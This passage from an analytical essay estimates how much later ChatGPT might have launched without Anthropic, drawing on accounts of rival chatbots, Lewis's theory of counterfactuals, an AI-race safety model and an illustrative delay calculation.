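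Galactica gave them another reason for doubt. Meta had trained it on 48 million scientific papers and advertised that it could summarise research and solve mathematics problems, but users found that it wrote plausible nonsense. Meta took the demo down on 17 November, at about the time OpenAI's executives ordered the launch of ChatGPT. Joelle Pineau, Meta's head of AI research, said in VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* that it had been a "low-key release" of a research project and that people had expected a product. OpenAI was about to take the same risk by releasing ChatGPT as a research preview, so the news that week was a reason to wait. Meta was also unlikely to try another public chatbot before the end of the year.

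Character.AI is harder to dismiss. Its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had led the work on LaMDA at Google, and Shazeer had helped invent the transformer, the design behind all the language models discussed here. Tiku (2022) reported in *‘Chat’ with Musk, Trump or Xi* on 7 October that Character.AI's test version was open to anyone and had logged hundreds of thousands of interactions in three weeks. The company therefore had a public product almost two months before OpenAI decided to rush, but no published account of ChatGPT's launch mentions Character.AI as a reason.

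Perhaps Character.AI looked like a different kind of product. People used it to talk to imitations of Einstein or Sherlock Holmes, with a warning that the characters made everything up. Such a product wouldn't have drawn attention away from an assistant that could explain a tax form or fix computer code.

DeepMind's Sparrow was much closer to ChatGPT in design. DeepMind, Google's sister company in London, trained it with human feedback and a set of rules, and it could search Google for evidence to support its answers. People who tried to make it break its rules succeeded 8% of the time. But Geoffrey Irving, the Sparrow paper's lead author, said in VentureBeat's *Why DeepMind isn't deploying its new AI chatbot* that DeepMind had not deployed it because it still had many biases and other flaws. Asked about commercial uses, he said, "We're not close to there." Anyone at OpenAI who read that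 interview would have had little reason to expect Sparrow to launch soon.

LaMDA was the most famous of these systems, because a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, had publicly claimed in June that it was sentient, though Google said the evidence didn't support him. SiliconANGLE's *Google begins rolling out its AI Test Kitchen machine learning app* (2022) reported that Google began letting people request access to LaMDA in August through its AI Test Kitchen app. The app offered three guided demos. In one, LaMDA described a place the user named, and in another it broke a goal into lists of tasks. The only open-ended conversation was about dogs, according to Wordtracker's *Google opens up LaMDA for testing*. OpenAI could see that Google had a strong chatbot and was moving very slowly towards releasing it.

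None of the five looked like an imminent threat in mid-November. Three were or had been public, and OpenAI had seen how people reacted to them. The other two belonged to companies that openly said they were being careful.

### The lesson of Stable Diffusion

OpenAI had recently lost a similar race in image generation. Its image generator, DALL-E 2, had safeguards that included blocking many requests. In August 2022 the start-up Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, a similar tool with far fewer limits. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* describes a model of a few gigabytes that anyone could download, adapt and use commercially. The smaller company "stole Dall-E's thunder", according to Axios' *In AI arms race, ethics may be the first casualty* (2023).

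By October, developers had downloaded the model 200,000 times and more than a million people had used Stability's own website for it, according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion startup Stability AI raises 101 million*. Stability's chief executive put the total at over ten million users a day across all channels. In early September, OpenAI had announced just over a million users for DALL-E 2. Stability supplied its own figures while it was raising money, so the ten million may be inflated. Even the lower numbers show that many people wanted AI they could try without asking permission.

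Roose reports that several OpenAI executives, including Altman, had also come to see their own safeguards on DALL-E 2 as heavy-handed and paternalistic.

This matters for the stay scenario because OpenAI would have had the same experience even without Anthropic. Its executives had just watched an obscure start-up with a comparable product take much of the attention, so they had reason to fear any small company with a good chatbot. That experience may also explain why they took an unconfirmed rumour about Anthropic so seriously. Forbes's version of Brockman's account also mentions Stable Diffusion as background to the launch. However, nobody had yet openly released a popular chat model, as Stability had done with its image model. Meta shared the full-size BlenderBot 3 only with approved researchers, and it wasn't in great demand.

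### Why the large companies held back

Google had been refusing to release its own chatbot for years. De Freitas began it as a side project called Meena, and his team wanted to release it in 2020, at least in a limited form. Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager, said Google's leaders refused because it didn't meet the company's principles on safety and fairness (*How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a Wall Street Journal investigation reprinted by Fox Business). The team renamed it LaMDA and kept improving it. In May 2021 Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, showed the public two prerecorded conversations in which it played Pluto and a paper airplane. De Freitas and Shazeer asked for a public demo, didn't get one, and left late that year.

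Google feared embarrassment, among other things. Microsoft had withdrawn its chatbot Tay within a day in 2016, after users got it to praise Hitler. Google's own troubles included the bitter departure in 2020 of Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher who had written about the risks of large language models, and later Lemoine's claims. Tiku also gave bad publicity as the reason large companies had less incentive to open their models to the public. She wrote before ChatGPT existed, so she couldn't have fitted the explanation to its later success.

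Google also had commercial reasons to hold back a chatbot. Kahn puts search at about 60% of Google's revenue, and a chatbot that gives one answer leaves less room for advertisements than a page of links. The Philadelphia Inquirer notes that a chatbot could make Google more liable for harmful or plagiarised answers. Google worried too about publishers, who depend on the visitors it sends them. Gebru thought Google lacked a strong enough business reason to risk its reputation.

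Google's leaders gave a similar account to staff at a company meeting in December 2022. According to CNBC's report, carried by Newsio (2022), a popular question was whether ChatGPT was a "missed opportunity", since Google had had LaMDA for a while. Pichai and Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI division, answered that Google had similar abilities but that mistakes would do it more harm, because people have to trust its answers. Entrepreneur quoted Dean as saying Google had to move "more conservatively than a small startup".

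Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in *Google Origins and AI Futures* (2025) that Google had invested too little in the technology and had been "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things". According to ITC.ua's *Google almost launched its own ChatGPT before OpenAI*, Mustafa Suleyman, who worked on LaMDA before he left Google, says that about half of those involved were ready to launch and the other half worried about safety and the search business.

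Fear was only part of the explanation, because Google's spokesman also said that a research prototype is a long way from a reliable product. A company would say this in any case, but LaMDA did sometimes invent restaurants when people asked it for recommendations, and Google's chatbot Bard made factual errors when Google previewed it in February 2023.

Most of these reasons apply to a company with a famous name and a profitable business to protect. They would have kept applying to Google through the winter, but they hardly applied to start-ups. Without Anthropic, the rival most likely to surprise OpenAI at short notice would therefore have been another start-up, and Character.AI was the only one with a popular open chatbot.

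### Was a rival chatbot close anyway?

Some evidence suggests that Google was about to change its mind. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Lemoine told The Washington Post that Google had planned to release LaMDA fully at the end of 2022. He also told The Wall Street Journal that Google had considered a release at its May 2022 conference but dropped the idea when his claims caused controversy inside the company. If OpenAI had learned of a year-end plan, it would have had good reason to hurry in November.

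But Lemoine is the only source for either plan. Google fired him in July 2022, so he wasn't there to see whether the plan for the end of the year was still in place that autumn.

In October 2025 Pichai said that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line", according to NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too*. He added that the chatbot still had many problems and wasn't yet at a level people would accept from Google. Because he was explaining how his company lost a lead, he is likely to remember Google as close behind even if it wasn't. His estimate would put Google's launch in early 2023, by which time OpenAI expected to have GPT-4 ready anyway.

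Another company could also have prompted the launch without releasing anything, since OpenAI reportedly hurried because of talk about a release that Anthropic wasn't planning. Axios' *How ChatGPT rewired the tech world* (2023) judged that Google's internal progress had matched or exceeded OpenAI's. Researchers moved between these companies and talked to one another, so a rumour could have spread that Google was about to open LaMDA to everyone. That would have been at least as frightening as the rumour about Anthropic, because Google could have put LaMDA in front of billions of people.

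The problem with this argument is that LaMDA had been in the news all year without, as far as is known, making OpenAI set a deadline. Google had shown it on stage, an engineer had called it sentient, and Google was slowly letting the public try it through an app. Two public chatbots had not led OpenAI to set a deadline either. On this evidence, a false rumour about Anthropic prompted OpenAI to act when competitors' real products had not, even though every lab with a really strong chatbot, including Anthropic, was keeping it from the public at the time.

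Anthropic would have alarmed OpenAI's executives much more than other rivals because they knew its founders and had seen them build GPT-3. They could expect Anthropic's chatbot to be a general assistant trained with human feedback, much like their own. Anthropic was also a start-up with no search business to protect, so a sudden launch was more plausible from Anthropic than from Google. The dispute over GPT-3 gave OpenAI reason to think Anthropic would be cautious, but apparently this didn't reassure anyone there.

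The timing of the rumour may have mattered as much as which company it was about. When BlenderBot came out in August, OpenAI had only just finished training GPT-4. By November it was within a few months of a big launch and had more to lose from being upstaged. So although OpenAI stayed calm about BlenderBot, it might not have ignored similar news three months later, and a rumour about Google or Character.AI might have had the same effect in November.

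However, there is no sign of anyone else who would have started that rumour. The evidence from November 2022 fits the view that everyone was holding back better than the idea that a rival was about to launch. Without Anthropic, no known event in the second half of that month would have led to a two-week deadline, although Altman's own wish for a preview before the holidays might have.

The case that another rival would have prompted the launch is stronger for 2023, because several rivals were under growing pressure to change the choices they had made up to November 2022. Google's engineers had been sending memos for years about adding chat to search. Some of its best researchers had left, partly out of frustration, and Character.AI was showing what a public chatbot could learn from its users. Shazeer said that the first time he applied their feedback, engagement rose by more than 30%. Dean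 told staff in December that Google was "absolutely looking" to get such models into real products, though ChatGPT's launch had already given him a reason to say so.

Rivals' later actions are weak evidence of what they would have done otherwise, because they were reacting to ChatGPT. Google reportedly declared a "code red" and proposed a faster safety review, and it announced Bard on 6 February 2023, less than ten weeks after ChatGPT's launch. That speed suggests that reluctance had held Google back more than technology had, so if it had decided to launch at any time that winter, it could have had a public chatbot by the spring. But we can't know whether Google would have made that decision without ChatGPT.

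### If only the siblings had stayed

If we assume only that the Amodeis stayed at OpenAI, Anthropic's other founders could still have left and started a similar company. There is no published account of what Brown, Clark, Kaplan, McCandlish or Olah would have done in that case, so most of what follows is conjecture.

They had the skills to start a company, given their work on GPT-3 and scaling laws. Other researchers in their position were doing so at the time. Former Google employees founded Cohere, Adept, Inflection, Inworld AI and Character.AI. Tiku links these departures partly to large companies' growing secrecy about their work. A group leaving OpenAI in 2021 would probably have found investors.

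However, the general trend doesn't show that another company would have filled Anthropic's role. Of those start-ups run by former Google staff, only Character.AI was aiming directly at consumers in October 2022, according to Tiku. Cohere built models for other businesses to adapt. A new company would have needed a general chatbot in testing by that autumn to give rise to the November rumour. Anthropic managed this with all its founders and a great deal of money. A smaller group without its best-known member might have taken months longer or chosen to do pure research.

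If OpenAI had settled the group's dispute with its leadership well enough to keep the siblings, most of Anthropic's other founders would also have had less reason to leave. If it hadn't, the siblings would have needed some other reason to stay. The two of them could have stayed while the other five founded a strong rival, but that seems a good deal less likely than nearly everyone staying or everyone eventually leaving.

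Such a rival might also have launched its chatbot instead of holding it back, because Dario would still have been at OpenAI and somebody else would have made the decision. Shazeer and De Freitas left Google because it wouldn't release their chatbot, and Pichai couldn't keep them without promising to release it. If the rival had launched, OpenAI would have faced a real competitor months before November, and ChatGPT could have come out earlier.

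## How long a delay: reasoning about causes and a worked estimate

If nobody at OpenAI had heard the rumour about Anthropic's chatbot, Altman might still have released ChatGPT in December 2022, or the company might have waited for GPT-4 in March 2023. To estimate a delay, we have to judge how likely each possibility is. We also have to decide what else would have been different, because we could get almost any answer if we were free to change anything about the past.

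### Choosing the imagined history

The philosopher David Lewis proposed that "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true if some possible world with both A and C is more similar to ours than any world with A but not C. However, it is hard to say what counts as similar.

Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, discusses an objection to the similarity test. Suppose Richard Nixon had a button that would launch a nuclear attack. It seems obvious that if he had pressed it, there would have been a nuclear war. But a world where he presses it and the signal fails looks much more like ours than a world where the war happens, so the test seems to give the wrong answer.

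Lewis replied by ranking kinds of similarity. The right world matches ours exactly until just before the change, departs from it through one tiny "miracle", such as a few extra neurons firing in Nixon's brain, and then follows the ordinary laws of nature. Lewis doesn't allow a second miracle in the wire to make the outcome resemble ours.

To estimate the rumour's effect, we therefore leave history unchanged up to mid-November 2022. By then, Anthropic is testing Claude, OpenAI has trained GPT-4, and Altman wants a preview before the holidays. We suppose only that the people who would have spread the rumour keep quiet, and ask what OpenAI does next. We don't treat a launch on 30 November as more likely because it actually happened.

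Lewis also warns against reasoning backwards from a change to its causes. In an example he borrowed from another philosopher, Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday and Jack is still furious, so if Jim asked for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is too proud to ask after a quarrel, so one could argue that if he asked, there must have been no quarrel, and Jack would help him. Lewis accepts that people sometimes reason like this, but thinks that we normally hold the past fixed. The quarrel still happened, Jim asks despite his pride, and Jack refuses.

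The Amodeis' case is very similar. One could argue that Dario would have stayed only if he had real authority, which he might then have used to delay ChatGPT. On Lewis's usual reading, the quarrels of 2020 still happen and Dario stays anyway, probably with much less influence. But Lewis allows a short transition before the change so that it isn't abrupt, and that transition could include a better offer from Altman in late 2020.

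### Judging what happens next

Lewis's test identifies the world to consider, but we still need grounds for saying what would happen in it. Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin, two political scientists, published six criteria for this in 1996, which Virmajoki (2020), in *Squeezing Water out of Stones*, sets out and criticises. Here is how each applies to the rumour:

- Clarity: state exactly what changes and what outcome should follow. No talk of an Anthropic chatbot reaches OpenAI's executives in November 2022, and OpenAI opens its first chatbot to the public later than it did.
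- Logical consistency: the assumptions must fit with one another and with the change. They do if Anthropic still exists and merely keeps its secret better.
- Historical consistency: alter as few known facts as possible. It takes very little to remove a piece of gossip, especially one that, according to Hao, was wrong about the timing.
- Theoretical consistency: rely on principles that fit established theory. The principle here is that a company hurries when it fears coming second, which is a standard idea in models of races.
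- Statistical consistency: rely on principles that fit established statistics. Nobody has counted how often AI companies hear such rumours and how often they then hurry, so this criterion gives no support.
- Projectability: the principle must also hold in other cases. Google hurried after ChatGPT came out, which fits, but OpenAI didn't hurry after Meta released BlenderBot.

Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, would accept evidence other than statistics, such as records of what leaders intended to do, because historians have few reliable statistical laws. The insiders' accounts are evidence of this kind. Levy also trusts short chains of events more than long ones, since less can intervene. By that standard, the link between the rumour and the launch about two weeks later is easier to trust than the link between the Amodeis' departure and the launch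 23 months later.

Long causal chains also become unlikely quickly because the probabilities of their steps multiply. Lebow (2000), in *What's So Different About a Counterfactual?*, imagines somebody arguing that Europe would have avoided the world wars if Mozart had lived to 65. The argument needs at least five steps, and even if each had a 50% chance, the chance of all five would be about 3%.

The stay scenario is harder to keep logically consistent than the rumour. The economist Robert Fogel argued that America would have grown almost as fast without railways, partly because someone would have invented the car engine sooner. Jon Elster objected that a society able to build cars early could also have built railways. The narrow version of the stay scenario can fail in the same way, because if unhappiness with OpenAI was enough to make Anthropic's other founders leave, it should have made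 the Amodeis leave too.

Lebow also warns that the change we imagine might prevent the situation we want to study. If Nixon had been president during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, he might have bombed the Soviet missiles. But a president that aggressive might already have overthrown Castro in 1961, leaving no missiles to bomb. Likewise, a Dario with enough authority to resist the launch in November 2022 would have had nearly two years to change OpenAI's plans, so the hurried decision we imagine him resisting might never have arisen.

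### Needed causes and replaceable ones

The rumour could have caused the November launch without being necessary for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives the example of two assassins who both take aim at a dictator. One fires and kills him, and the other sees this and doesn't fire. The first assassin's shot caused the death, but without it the second assassin would have killed the dictator.

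Reuters's sources could therefore be right that the rumour led Altman to give the order, but the launch date might hardly have changed without the rumour, because Altman also wanted to launch before the holidays. Only the change in date matters for the Amodei question.

A replacement trigger may also take time to arrive. Historians often cite a Vietcong attack on the American base at Pleiku in 1965 as a reason the United States escalated the Vietnam War. But Levy quotes McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, as saying that "Pleikus are like streetcars; if you miss one, another will come along shortly." If OpenAI had not heard the rumour, the delay would have depended on how soon another trigger came along. The company planned to launch a chatbot with GPT-4 anyway, so it didn't need a new trigger to launch one eventually.

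### What a model of races adds

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a mathematical model of the principle that fear of a rival makes a company hurry. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

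A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. If e is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. Each team chooses the best safety level it can, given what the others choose, which is called a Nash equilibrium. The result depends on what the teams know:

- If no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, they all choose a safety level of μ/(en).
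- If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses x/(en − e + 1), so weak teams take the most risk.
- If everyone's capability is public, the best team wins and chooses Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second-best team.

Safety can't go above 1 in any of these cases. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, the formulas give a 0% chance of disaster when the teams know nothing, 33% when they know their own capabilities and 42% when they know everyone's. Knowledge raises the risk here because a leader that sees a close rival cuts its safety to stay ahead. More enmity always raises the risk, and more teams do in most cases. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to merge. The wide version of the stay scenario would have much the same effect as a merger, since OpenAI and Anthropic would never have separated.

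We can extend the model's public case by adding a false belief. Suppose the enmity is 1 and the leading team is 0.6 ahead, so it would choose a safety level of 0.6. If a rumour convinces the team that its lead is only 0.1, it cuts its safety to 0.1, and the chance of disaster rises from 40% to 90%. The team gains nothing, because it would have won anyway. In Hao's account of November 2022, OpenAI similarly hurried to beat a launch that Anthropic wasn't planning.

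The model fits the case badly in other ways. It measures safety rather than dates, and OpenAI saved time mainly by using an older language model it had already trained. The model's race has one winner and then ends, while Anthropic became a major company despite launching second. Above all, every team in the model tries to win, but Anthropic had chosen not to launch.

A newer model, from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), may fit that last feature better. In it, two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, secrecy usually helps. OpenAI heard that Anthropic had a chatbot but apparently didn't hear that Anthropic meant to keep it private. Knowing that might have calmed OpenAI's executives.

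*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental support for the general idea. People played a simplified race in which they chose between safe and unsafe development. Those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and players also responded to what their opponents had just done. The experiment and the models make it more plausible that the rumour brought the launch forward, but we can't use them to estimate by how many weeks.

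### A worked estimate

Putting numbers on an imagined history can show which disagreements matter. Scoblic, Karvetski and Tetlock (2021) did this for supposed turning points between the United States and China in *Did Sino-American Relations Have to Deteriorate?* They estimated the probabilities implied by four schools of expert opinion, then changed one past event at a time. Most forecasts barely changed. Even for the school most worried about China, stronger Taiwanese defences in the past lowered the chance of China lashing out militarily only from 39% to 32%. Their estimates were readings of other people's views, and the numbers below are just as open to dispute.

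Every input here is illustrative. Let p be the chance that the rumour was needed for the November date. If it wasn't needed, the delay is zero. Otherwise, OpenAI launches when another trigger arrives or GPT-4 is ready, whichever comes first. Let T be the time between the actual launch and GPT-4's release on 14 March 2023, which is 104 days, or about 3.4 months. Let h be the monthly rate at which other triggers arrive.

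The chance that no trigger has arrived after t months is e^(−ht), where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718, not enmity. Adding up that chance over the whole period from 0 to T gives the average wait, and multiplying by p gives the expected delay:

Expected delay = p × (1 − e^(−hT)) / h

The insiders' accounts make it likely that fear of a rival set the deadline, but Altman had other reasons to launch, so take p as 0.7. No other rival seemed about to launch, so take h as 0.2, which means one trigger every five months on average. The average wait is then about 2.5 months and the expected delay about 1.7 months, which would put the launch in late January 2023. Other values give these delays, in months:

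| Illustrative inputs | h = 0 | h = 0.2 | h = 0.5 | h = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| p = 0.7 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| p = 0.9 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 0.9 |

(When h is 0, no other trigger ever comes, and the expected delay is simply p times T.)

Late January is an average, not an especially likely launch date. The formula treats every week alike and ignores the holidays. Suppose instead that the rumour was needed, and that without it there was a 40% chance of launching two weeks late and a 60% chance of waiting until 14 March. With p still at 0.7, the expected delay is 1.6 months, almost the same as before, even though OpenAI never launches in January.

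The result also depends on when GPT-4 would have been ready for the public. If OpenAI had kept to the January launch that Altman remembers, T would be about two months at most, and the expected delay would fall to about 1.2 months.

### Adding restraint and talent

The estimate so far covers only the missing rumour. In the wide version, the Amodeis might also have delayed the launch past March, or their group might have helped OpenAI launch before November.

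For restraint, I assume a 50% chance that Dario still had his authority in late 2022, a 60% chance that he would then have opposed a public chatbot, and a 30% chance that he would then have won a long delay. The chance of a long delay is the product of these, about 9%, which I round to 10%. I base its length on the further six months that OpenAI considered for GPT-4, which would put ChatGPT's launch in mid-September 2023, about 9.5 months late. I treat a shorter internal delay, such as a few more weeks of testing, as a lower h, because the siblings would have made a weak trigger less likely to produce a launch.

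For talent, suppose a 75% chance that the group would have given OpenAI a good chatbot much sooner, and a 20% chance that OpenAI would then have released it early instead of keeping it for research. That makes 15%. Take the launch as six months early, at the end of May 2022. In the remaining 75% of cases, the earlier estimate of 1.7 months applies:

(0.75 × 1.7) + (0.10 × 9.5) − (0.15 × 6) = about 1.3 months

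With these inputs there is a little over a 60% chance of a later launch, a 15% chance of an earlier one and otherwise no change. Changing one input at a time gives the following:

| Illustrative input | Range tried | Expected delay in months |
|---|---|---|
| p, the chance that the rumour was needed | 0.4 to 0.9 | 0.8 to 1.7 |
| h, the monthly rate of other triggers | 0.5 to 0 | 0.9 to 1.8 |
| Chance that restraint pushes the launch past March | 0% to 25% | 0.6 to 2.5 |
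| Chance that talent brings the launch forward | 40% to 0% | −0.6 to 2.5 |

The chance of an early launch affects the result most, and it is the only input in the table that can make the expected delay negative, which happens when it exceeds about a third. Changing either restraint or talent by ten percentage points changes the expected delay by nearly 0.8 months, while the same change in p changes it by only about 0.2 months. Unfortunately, there is much better evidence about the rumour than about what the seven people who left OpenAI would have done had they stayed.

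### Why the two main facts can't be added together

In the wide version there is no Anthropic, so nobody holds Claude back or spreads a rumour about it. It is therefore a mistake to add the three to six months for which Anthropic held Claude back to the nearly three and a half months by which the rumour hurried OpenAI, for a total of between six and ten months.

Anthropic's restraint is evidence of how Dario might have behaved at OpenAI, and the estimate accounts for it in the 10% chance of a long delay. The length of Anthropic's wait doesn't indicate how long that delay would have been, because he would have been arguing about a different product with a different chief executive. The estimate accounts for the missing rumour separately, through p. The two effects can't simply be added together, because if Dario had held the launch back until September, it would no longer matter that no rumour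 had hurried it in November.

In the narrow version, Anthropic's other founders might still have started a rival, and a rumour about its chatbot would have worked against the Amodeis' restraint. Assuming, for illustration, a 25% chance that such a company would have prompted a similar rumour at the same time, the expected delay from the missing rumour alone would fall from 1.7 months to 1.3.
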